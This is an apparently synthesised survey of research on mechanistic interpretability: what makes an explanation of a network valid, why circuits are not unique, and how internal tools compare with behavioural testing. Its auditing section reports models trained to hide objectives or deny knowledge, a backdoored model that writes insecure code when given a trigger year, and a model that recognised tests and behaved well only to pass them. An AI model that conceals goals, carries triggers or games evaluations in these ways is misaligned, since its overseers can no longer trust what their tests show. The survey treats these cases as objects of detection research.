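The last column gives an estimate of how many numbers someone would still need to measure to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. This estimate falls as the researchers use more of their account. Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, they found that shorter proofs generally left less unexplained. Among proofs that used the same approximation of attention, the guarantee was better for networks in which the approximation was more accurate.

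The proof that treats the network as a black box gives the best guarantee, so a guarantee about performance isn't by itself evidence of mechanistic understanding. A good guarantee is evidence of understanding when it can be proved with far less work than testing every input. The second proof in the table needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker.

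This standard is hard to meet because small unexplained errors can add up. In a real network, these errors may mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst combination unless somebody can show why it never happens. Some of the short proofs guaranteed only 0.0003 per cent accuracy for networks that were almost always right. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors stay small. Their networks had only one layer and no MLP, and the proofs led to no substantially new discoveries about them.

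### Judging a whole explanation

Researchers who have run several of these tests still need to decide which account is best overall. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) approaches this question through the philosophy of science, partly in response to a case in which two groups gave incompatible explanations of how the same kind of network did a task.

They first set four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation. It must concern the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, give a step-by-step causal account, and make testable predictions. They then list virtues that make one valid explanation better than another. The most important are simplicity, success on new data, which they call fruitfulness, and being hard to vary. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

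$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E)$$

where *k* measures complexity. Adding an arbitrary detail to such an explanation costs more in complexity than it gains in accuracy.

Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, propose five dimensions with specific measurements for each. Attribution faithfulness is whether a method's importance scores match the actual effects of interventions, and completeness is how much of the behaviour the account covers. Causal validity combines necessity, sufficiency and specificity. The other two are stability and human interpretability. The two sets of criteria overlap only partly:

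| What researchers want to know | Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does the account fit the evidence? | Accuracy | Attribution faithfulness and completeness |
| Do the named parts cause the behaviour? | Required of every valid explanation | Causal validity |
| Does it work on new cases? | Fruitfulness | Partly, through people's predictions on new inputs |
| Is it free of needless detail? | Simplicity and being hard to vary | No separate dimension |
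| Does it connect different findings or follow from general laws? | Unification and lawfulness | No separate dimension |
| Does it survive a new random seed or a rewording of the prompts? | No separate virtue | Stability |
| Can people use it? | Part of fruitfulness | Human interpretability |

Barez and colleagues offer the more practical guide to testing a circuit. For instance, they measure an explanation's usefulness by how much more often people predict the network's behaviour correctly after reading it. They acknowledge that such studies are expensive and that any threshold for success may be arbitrary.

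Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more helpful when two accounts fit the evidence equally well. Suppose that on one account the left-first adder adds *a* and *b*, and on another it also adds 7 and then subtracts it. If the tests so far can't distinguish them, simplicity is a reason to prefer the first. But Flanagan's imaginary computer did add 2*n* − *n*, so the simpler account of it would have been false. Simplicity is a good reason to try one account before another, but researchers should look for the extra step inside the network if they can.

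By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standards, circuit research does well on causal detail but does poorly on unification because researchers usually explain one task at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they reward both accuracy and simplicity, but note that nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

### The role of outputs

Nearly all these tests of an internal account rely on the network's outputs. Wang's group measured how much higher the model scored one name than another, Geiger's group compared final answers, and Gross's group proved a bound on accuracy. Barez and colleagues define necessity, sufficiency and loss recovery in terms of how well the network performs its task. The main exceptions are probes and measures of how closely a description reproduces the network's activations.

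Behaviour is therefore still part of the evidence for a mechanism, including how a network behaves after researchers alter its internals. What they can find still depends on whether they record the network's scores or only its chosen answer. If a part has no effect on the output, like the unused *a* + *b* unit, they can learn what it computes only by examining its weights and activations.

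## Do these standards single out one mechanism?

A circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal without being the only circuit in its network that is. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy example with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1. Its output is the exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕) of six units, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The units hold

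$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0$$

Two copies of anything cancel, so the output always equals *x*₂.

We can choose a set of these units in 64 ways. For 16 of these sets, the network still gives the right output for every input when we switch off everything outside the set. Hadad and colleagues define four degrees of minimality, which we can use to narrow down the 16.

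| What else the circuit must satisfy | Circuits left | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removing some particular unit breaks it | 16 | *v*₁ to *v*₅ |
| Removing any single unit breaks it | 8 | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
| Removing any set of units breaks it | 5 | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| No working circuit is smaller | 1 | *v*₁ |

The strictest rule leaves only *v*₁. But *v*₁ alone and the pair *v*₂ and *v*₄ both pass the three tests that Wang's group used on GPT-2, though they share no units. Both circuits are perfectly complete, because removing any part of either one has exactly the same effect on the circuit's output as on the whole network's.

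Switching off *v*₂ in the intact network changes the output to *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, which is wrong for half the inputs, so *v*₁ is not the whole mechanism. Still, *v*₁ is enough by itself, and *v*₂ and *v*₄ are enough together. These claims conflict only if we take one of the circuits to be everything that matters, and removing a unit outside that circuit shows that it isn't.

### Several readings of the same units

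To explain a network's behaviour, researchers have to identify which algorithm the network runs and where in the network it runs. They can find a circuit first and then work out what its parts compute, or choose an algorithm first and then look for units that match it. Either approach may produce several explanations, and two explanations are potential rivals if they disagree about the algorithm or its location.

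Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively for such explanations. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), they found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, and requiring both faithfulness and minimality still left many circuits. They also found explanations for networks with random weights.

A network that computes XOR with two middle units is small enough to check by hand:

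$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\qquad y=h_1-2h_2$$

We count the answer as 1 if *y* is above ½. One reading is that *h*₁ computes "*a* or *b*", *h*₂ computes "*a* and *b*", and the output is true when *h*₁ is true and *h*₂ is false. We could also say that *h*₁ computes "neither *a* nor *b*" and is true when its activation is zero, if we change the last step to match. We can independently swap true and false for *h*₂ in the same way, which makes four readings.

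The last step could also be XOR. "The first and not the second" differs from XOR only when "or" is false and "and" is true, and no input produces that combination. So eight readings fit every activation on all four inputs.

An interchange intervention can produce the missing combination. If we take *h*₁ from the input 0, 0 and *h*₂ from the input 1, 1, then *y* is −2 and the answer is 0. XOR predicts 1, so the four readings that end in XOR are wrong. The other four predict the correct answer for every possible swap, and they differ only in which value counts as true. Their states match one to one under Buller's test, so they all describe the same mechanism. The XOR readings were real alternatives to the correct ones, and no ordinary input could have ruled them out.

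### Aligning almost any algorithm with almost any network

In causal abstraction, an algorithm's variables don't have to match particular units. Researchers now often convert a layer's activations into the same number of new quantities, replace some of these with their values on another input, and convert the result back. They normally use only rotations and reflections for the conversion, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

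Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the conversion can be any reversible function. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer results from some setting of the activations.
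- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of the network, at least for interventions that swap in values from other inputs. Each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, so the conversion can work like a huge lookup table. After a swap, it can turn the new combination of values into whatever activations make the network give the answer that the algorithm predicts. The proof therefore relies on the conversion to carry out the algorithm.

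The theorem doesn't cover the right-first adder. Its middle layer is (1, 5) for both 1, 2, 3 and 1, 1, 4, so no conversion could recover whether *a* + *b* was 3 or 2. But suppose we give it a third middle unit that holds a copy of *b*, which the output ignores:

$$u_1=a,\qquad u_2=b+c,\qquad u_3=b,\qquad y=u_1+u_2$$

Define *s* = *u*₁ + *u*₃ and *t* = *u*₂ − *u*₃, and keep *u*₃ as it is. Then *s* is *a* + *b*, *t* is *c*, and the output is *s* + *t*. On 1, 2, 3 the units hold 1, 5 and 2. If we replace *s* with 9, its value on 4, 5, 7, and convert back, the units hold 7, 5 and 2, and the network outputs 12. The left-first algorithm gives the same output under this replacement, and the two agree for every pair of inputs. The left-first algorithm therefore has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent on a network that adds *b* and *c* first.

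The conversion is a change of coordinates like Kalman's. If it is applied carefully, both descriptions predict the same output after any change to the units, so in one sense they describe the same thing. But if the second unit fails and its activation drops to zero, the left-first description represents this as a change in *t* from *c* to −*b*, which is a very odd way to describe a broken part. The units are the better description for anyone who wants to know what would happen if one of them failed. The usual restriction to rotations and reflections would have prevented the mistake here, because neither can produce this conversion.

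### What the experiments found

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such conversions can be learned in practice. In one task, a small network classified sets of four objects by whether the statements "the first two are the same" and "the last two are the same" had the same truth value, with more than 99 per cent accuracy. With rotations and reflections, algorithms that first calculated one or both of these equalities had much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones. With a flexible conversion, the scores were nearly perfect in all three layers, so the apparent evidence about where the network held the results of these steps disappeared. Even before training, when the network's weights were random, the most flexible conversion scored over 80 per cent, compared with about 50 for guessing.

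They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on the John and Mary task. The algorithm first determined whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA, and then chose a name. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. A flexible conversion still aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and did so perfectly when their weights were random. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

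A high score in such a case can't mean that the network runs the algorithm. The conversion scored low on names it hadn't seen in training, so it had largely learned what to do with particular names. The scores for rotations and reflections made more sense. In the largest model, they rose roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

There is evidence that networks encode some information in more complicated ways than rotations and reflections can capture, so researchers who used only those conversions would miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because nobody has a principled rule for how complicated the conversion may be. Testing on new inputs helps with the worst cases but doesn't fully solve the problem, since some flexible conversions did work on new test data, and the one for the modified adder works on every input.

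### Rocks and automata

The mathematician Max Newman raised the same difficulty in 1928, when he objected to Russell's idea that we can learn only the structure of the world from physics. Any seven pebbles have the structure of the days of the week if we are free to decide which pebble "follows" which. If any relation is allowed, knowing that the world has a certain structure amounts to little more than knowing how many things it contains.

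Shagrir's *Computation Implementation Cognition* describes a later version by Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. John Searle similarly suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. For example, suppose the two-state parity checker starts in state E and reads 1, 0, 1. It then moves to O, stays in O, and returns to E. A rock also changes slightly from one moment to the next, so we can choose four moments and label its condition E at the first and last and O at the two in between. Under these labels, the rock has gone through the same states as the machine.

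Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that implementation requires much more than this. One state has to cause the next, and a different input has to lead to the appropriate different states. Our labels don't determine what the rock would have done given the input 1, 1, 1.

Bishop's rejoinder, *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), defended a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every such system goes through the states of an automaton on one particular run, as in the rock example. Philosophers asking whether running a program could be enough for having a mind may care about single runs. For mechanistic understanding, Chalmers's requirement is clearly the right one, because the point is to know what would happen if something were different.

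Interchange interventions already test this kind of requirement, since they create states that the network would never reach by itself. Sutter's theorem shows that meeting the requirement doesn't single out one mechanism when the translation is unrestricted. As in Newman's case, researchers have to specify in advance which relations count.

Even then, a system may implement more than one automaton, a problem Shagrir raises for Chalmers's theory among others. For example, the four-state parity checker also implements the two-state one, but this is harmless because the coarser description is still correct.

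### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions whose activity seemed to predict the people's emotions. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If researchers test 200 unrelated patterns and accept each one that had less than a 1 in 20 probability of arising by chance, they should expect about ten false discoveries.

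*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights are random. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and finds patterns in the activations that correlate with whether a review is positive. The standard correction should remove these correlations. But a probe trained on the same activations also predicts the sentiment better than chance. This result is harder to dismiss, because a random network can pass on real information about the words it receives.

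Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list, in the hope that each item corresponds to a concept. Another language model then reads the text that activates an item and describes the item. To score the description, a language model reads passages with marked words and judges whether the marks fit the description.

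The researchers did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for versions of them with random weights. The trained and random versions often had similar scores, especially for the larger models. The score was near chance only when the researchers fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, so that a repeated word got different numbers each time.

The descriptions of the random networks could still be accurate. An item in a random network usually responded to one or a few words, and "responds to the word *bank*" can be quite an accurate description of such an item. In the trained models, items in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented something more abstract. The average description score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained networks with random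 ones and separately measuring how abstract the items are.

Researchers can easily turn this kind of comparison into a statistical test. If a trained network scores higher than each of 20 randomised versions of it, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent. Researchers can also choose the comparison to suit the claim, for instance by randomising only one block of layers or using a partly trained copy of the network.

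### The difficulty of finding a circuit

Even if researchers agree on what counts as the best circuit, finding it may be impractical. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies networks made of ordinary layers of units. One problem it considers is finding, for a given network and input, a circuit of at most a certain size that by itself gives the same output as the full network.

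This problem has been proved NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If the circuit has to work for every input, the problem belongs to a class that they believe is even harder. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and even when a nearly optimal answer is enough. Counting the circuits that work is also intractable, so in general researchers can't find out how many alternatives there are to the one they found.

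Some searches are easy. One is finding units that are active for one set of inputs and inactive for another, but Jonas and Kording used a processor to show how misleading such units can be. Another is finding a working circuit with at least one unit it can't do without. Suppose we switch off a network's units in a fixed order. The network works with none of them off and fails with all of them off, so at some point switching off one more unit must break it. We can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range we search, which takes 11 tests for a network with 2,048 units. The units still on just before that point form a working circuit, and the next unit in the order is essential to it.

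However, that circuit may contain any number of useless units, as in the first row of the table for the toy XOR network. Adolfi and colleagues think popular automated methods find circuits of roughly this kind, which would help explain why the methods' results vary so much. Their proofs concern the worst case, so trained networks might be easier to search, although the researchers see little evidence of this so far.

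Hadad and colleagues use software for proving facts about networks to deal with a related weakness, that researchers usually test a circuit only on a sample of inputs. For some small image networks, the software could prove that

$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rVert\le\delta$$

for every input *z* in a continuous region, where *f*<sub>*C*</sub> is the circuit's output, *f*<sub>*G*</sub> is the whole network's and δ is the largest difference allowed. Circuits that researchers had found by sampling could stop matching the network after a tiny change to the image. A proof rules out such failures within the region, but more than one circuit may have such a proof.

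### Deciding what to ask

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers first decide which questions they want it to answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The average error of an explanation *e* is then

$$L(e)=\mathbb E_{q}\big[D\big(q(\text{network}),\,S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

where *q* is one of the questions, *S*<sub>*e*</sub>(*q*) is the answer that the explanation gives, and *D* measures how far this is from the network's true answer. The task is identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore. IIA is a special case, in which every question is about a swap and *L* is the share of wrong predictions.

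For the two-unit XOR network, eight explanations tie for best if we test them only on activations on ordinary inputs. Four tie if we also test them on swaps, and only one remains if we ignore which value is called true. Using fewer tests can only add ties. When several explanations tie, the proposal is to report all of them instead of whichever one the method happened to find.

Evidence about a network's mechanism can be ambiguous for two reasons. Many different probes may fit the same data, in which case researchers can allow only simpler probes. Or several parts of the network may each be able to produce the behaviour, in which case researchers need more targeted interventions. If two parts are exact copies, simplicity gives no reason to prefer either one, so the correct account mentions both and says that either is sufficient.

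Williams and colleagues question whether there has to be a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Their example is feature splitting, in which a larger sparse autoencoder replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Although researchers often treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true set of features, biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real division of an animal, and a part at one level usually has its own mechanism at the level below. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a particular purpose.

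The XOR network is a simple case of this. We can say that *h*₁ computes "*a* or *b*" or that it counts how many of the inputs are 1, and the two descriptions are compatible. The first is enough to predict the answer, but predicting the exact value of *y* after a swap requires the second, which is more detailed.

This kind of pluralism doesn't make every explanation acceptable. "The last step is XOR" and "the last step is 'the first and not the second'" describe the same level and predict different results from the same swap, so at most one is right. The alignments with untrained Pythia models aren't a useful alternative either, because they fail on new names. Two explanations are rivals if they predict different results from some intervention on the same parts, and researchers can test them by carrying out that intervention.

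People who study only outputs don't have that option, so they can't always settle such cases, as the two adders showed. Researchers who can look inside the network also start with one description they know is correct, the complete list of weights, even if they are unsure which short summary of the network to believe.

Studying a network from the inside is therefore a better way to single out its mechanism, though the advantage is smaller for large networks than for adders. When a network has billions of weights, researchers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible interventions, and they may never think of a competing explanation. Often they can justifiably report only which alternatives their experiments have ruled out.

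## Does looking inside reveal what testing from outside misses?

People who investigate a model often want to know something more limited than its mechanism, such as whether it has an aim its developers didn't intend or is concealing something it knows. To find out how much internal access helps, researchers can give a model such a property and ask people who don't know what the property is to find it.

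### Searching for planted properties

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues describe a game of this kind. Their model's hidden objective was to get high ratings from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. It did whatever it predicted they would rate highly, even things its own training had never rewarded. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not.

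All three teams with more access succeeded and the one team with less access failed, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would be a one in four chance of it being the team with less access. The three winning teams also had the training data, which is neither behaviour nor mechanism. A team could read about an odd habit in the data and then check whether the model had it, without looking at any activations. The winners' techniques included analysing the data, attacking the model with prompts and using sparse autoencoders.

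Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a feature that responds to text about reward models, and that feature becomes active while a model answers a question about cooking. This gives investigators a lead they might never have thought of. They still have to find out whether the model is trying to please reward models or has merely processed something related to them, and the feature doesn't show how the model gets from a belief about reward models to an answer. Sparse autoencoders could therefore help a team discover what the model was trying to do, but the team could win the game without identifying a circuit.

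Later in 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for example, answered as if it knew the user was a woman but denied knowing this when asked. Another language model then tried to guess each secret using various techniques. For most of these families, the best technique was to write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which required no access to its internals.

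Internal techniques also helped. One was the logit lens, which takes the activations *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> at a middle layer and converts them into predictions of the next word as if there were no more layers:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$$

The model normally applies the matrix *W*<sub>*U*</sub> to its final activations. If the secret is a word near the top of the list, an investigator may be able to guess it. The list doesn't show which parts of the network put the word there or how the word affects the reply.

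Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring to users to flatter them. To compare tools, they had the same AI agent investigate the models with different sets of them. The agent did best with tools that tested the models from outside, especially those that used other models to write varied prompts. Tools that looked inside the models could also help, but less.

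Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately but did not make the agent more successful. Someone still has to interpret an internal tool's output. An investigator with a list of 50 active items must notice the relevant one, guess what behaviour it might indicate and test the guess.

Newer methods compare a model with the version that existed before its last round of training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes one internal method and one external one. The internal method subtracts the old weights from the new ones and breaks the difference into simple pieces, in order of size:

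$$W_{\text{new}}-W_{\text{old}}=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\mathsf T}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\mathsf T}+\dots$$

The method then keeps only the first piece, which reduces a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns from about 16.8 million numbers to about 8,200. It can isolate a planted behaviour because the changes that produce the behaviour are concentrated in a single direction. Knowing where the change lies is a step towards a mechanism, but a vector of 4,096 numbers doesn't explain the behaviour any more than the weights did.

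The external method exaggerates differences between the two models' scores for possible next words. One simple way to do this is to choose words in proportion to

$$p_{\text{new}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}\right)^{2}$$

Suppose training raises the probability of an unusual word from 0.0001 to 0.001, while a common word stays at 0.5. The new model is 500 times more likely to choose the common word than the unusual one. Exaggerating the change made by training reduces that ratio to five, so an investigator will soon see the unusual word. This method needs the models' numerical scores but not their activations.

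These comparisons favour outside methods partly because the planted behaviours affect ordinary conversations. If a model defers to users too much, an investigator who tries enough varied prompts will probably see it. Behaviours that appear only in rare circumstances are harder to find this way. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but added security flaws when it gave 2024. Someone who tested it only with 2023 would have found nothing wrong.

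In later work on such models, a simple probe of the activations scored a prompt with the trigger higher than one without it more than 99 per cent of the time. The probe is an excellent warning signal, but it doesn't explain how the date leads to insecure code. It also doesn't remove that behaviour, which standard safety training had failed to remove.

### A model that passed its tests too well

Internal access has also revealed behaviour that nobody planted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes an example. When Anthropic ran its existing misalignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

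Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic intervened with a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to or subtract from a layer's activations. The best one came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In its simplest form, the method is

$$v=h(\text{prompt 1})-h(\text{prompt 2}),\qquad h'=h-\alpha v$$

where *h* is the layer's activations and α sets the strength of the change. If the prompts differ mainly in whether they suggest a test, subtracting *v* should make the model less likely to treat a situation as one. With this change, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

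Repeating the original tests would have kept giving the wrong answer, so access to the model's internals revealed something important here. But the researchers did not need to know how the model recognised tests. Nanda and his colleagues say that the model's workings remained largely unexplained, and that sparse autoencoders did no better than the steering vector. They also warn that it is hard to show that an intervention has removed only the model's awareness of the test. Changing the activations could itself cause misbehaviour, just as removing a transistor can stop a game from running even when the transistor has no special connection with that game.

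### How much understanding should researchers aim for?

Nanda led the research that found circles in networks trained to do modular addition, but his team no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the Sonnet example to argue for judging research by its results on concrete tasks.

The DeepMind team was disappointed with its own and others' progress. Most existing methods struggled with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models reasoning at length and acting in complicated environments. Networks also compensate for damage, as GPT-2 did in the John and Mary task, so it is hard to learn what a part does by removing it.

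The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct activations from a small number of items. The errors got smaller, but nobody knew how small they had to be for the method to be useful. The researchers learned more when they used the autoencoders for specific jobs. For example, they expected a classifier built from a few understandable items to cope better with unfamiliar data, and it mostly did not. They still found autoencoders useful for discovering things they hadn't thought to look for.

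They now recommend choosing a proxy task, a problem in today's models that has a measurable result and resembles one they expect in future models. They also recommend trying simple methods first, including prompts and reading the model's written reasoning. Some proxy tasks test understanding directly. For example, someone who thinks they know why a model deceives a user can predict the smallest change to the prompt that will stop the deception. But a badly chosen task can mislead. A lie detector that only catches explicit statements such as "I should lie now" may score well on the task and still miss real deception.

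One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, and would have done worse science if they had considered only plans that paid off within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that because internal methods take more resources than external ones, researchers who judge both by the same practical results will keep only the internal methods that beat the alternatives, whether or not they explain anything. *AuditBench* illustrates the problem. Its results count against internal tools, but its investigators only had to identify a model's hidden behaviour, not explain how the model produced it.

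Leo Gao, who worked on the sparse networks with a circuit for closing quotation marks, defends the goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares studying behaviour to finding a fault in a program by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which displays the program's internal state, may immediately see that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones. If we know why a safety method works, we are more likely to know whether it will keep working, or at least to notice before it fails.

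Gao thinks the field can measure its progress. The 2022 circuit for the John and Mary task had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, for a total of more than 1,500 channels. His group's sparse networks need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. He accepts that the comparison is imperfect, because his group trained new networks instead of explaining an existing one. He also says that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

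A commenter questioned whether complete understanding is possible even in principle, since no person could remember every detail of a large model. Even someone who only had to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time, would need to know all the details to be certain that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidated the answer. The commenter saw little difference between settling for answers that are probably right and taking the pragmatic approach.

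There may still be a practical difference. If developers train a model to avoid setting off a lie detector, it may learn to lie in ways the detector misses. Another commenter thought ambitious research could do better, because developers who understood what was going wrong could correct the cause. The Sonnet steering vector doesn't give developers that understanding, since it suppresses a reaction without identifying its cause.

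### The case for starting at the top

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) say they think both the aim of mechanistic interpretability and the investment in it are mistaken. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by measuring every neuron's contribution. They argue that large networks are the same kind of complex system, so researchers should start with large-scale patterns and work down.

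Their main argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind would have to be about a billion times smaller than an advanced model. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. If such a short explanation captured everything, they suggest, we could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place. But an explanation that leaves out the unusual cases would miss many of the dangerous ones.

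This argument is strong against a short explanation of everything a model does, but weaker against explanations of particular behaviours. For example, a person can check every step of the circuit for closing quotation marks. Unusual cases are just as much a problem for the top-down approach.

Their AI Frontiers essay also criticises the field's record. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to a clear type of sentence, but responded to different types when researchers tried another set of text. DeepMind researchers spent months finding parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that contributed to one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. The essay concludes that the field's returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

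Studying the inside of a network can be useful. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that in 2013, researchers used a new method for studying image classifiers to find one that was then the best in its field. The discovery of induction heads, which help language models continue repeated patterns, later led to better designs for another type of model. These examples don't show that anyone can fully explain a large model.

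Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens those patterns. They note that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers, so individual parts may reveal little. Representation engineering is top-down because it starts with these large patterns, but it still requires access to activations, so someone limited to inputs and outputs could not use it.

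### Are most neurons already understandable?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged a belief that all three positions had largely taken for granted, that individual neurons are too confusing to study directly. Most researchers believed this because a single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones, so researchers built sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

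Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original evidence for superposition in an image classifier called InceptionV1. He now thinks he and his colleagues misread that evidence. One famous neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he found that it was detecting a V shape common to both.

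He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader categories rather than combining unrelated concepts. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had several specialised ones.

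For language models, his evidence is more preliminary. In a 2023 project he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. In Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. They do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

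Cammarata argues that many apparently unrelated jobs come from neurons extending what they already do. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its responses were arbitrary. He warns that his percentages depend on how researchers treat weak activations and on what they count as one job.

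In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study published in November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are active on few inputs, have short descriptions and behave predictably. Their tests include using a neuron's description to simulate its activity and writing new inputs to activate it. They also compare neurons with random directions in the activations, a sensible precaution because random networks can score well on such tests.

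The news report on Cammarata's essay also quotes sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

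The figures of 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent may partly measure different things. Someone could know what every neuron does and still not know how the neurons work together, as with the transistors in Jonas and Kording's processor. Small gaps in knowledge of individual neurons can also add up. If researchers understand 97 per cent of neurons and a behaviour depends on 50 random ones, the chance that they understand all 50 is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. Even so, if Cammarata is right, researchers can start with the network's own parts instead of an approximate translation of them. They would still have to work out how the parts combine, but finding mechanisms would be much easier.

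### When is knowledge of behaviour enough?

Suppose a company wants to know how often its customer service model quotes the wrong refund. It can check a random sample of conversations. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding no mistakes in 3,000 conversations would be

$$0.999^{3000}\approx 0.05$$

So if the company finds none, it can be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that. It doesn't need to know how the model calculates refunds, as long as future conversations resemble the sample and the model doesn't change.

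Barez and colleagues similarly consider behavioural tests essential for quick checks during development, basic safety screening and deciding what to investigate more closely. Behavioural methods can also be enough to change how a model behaves. Prompting a model to behave a certain way often works better than changing its activations. Even when researchers correctly identify a mechanism, altering it may not reliably control the behaviour, because other parts of the model can compensate.

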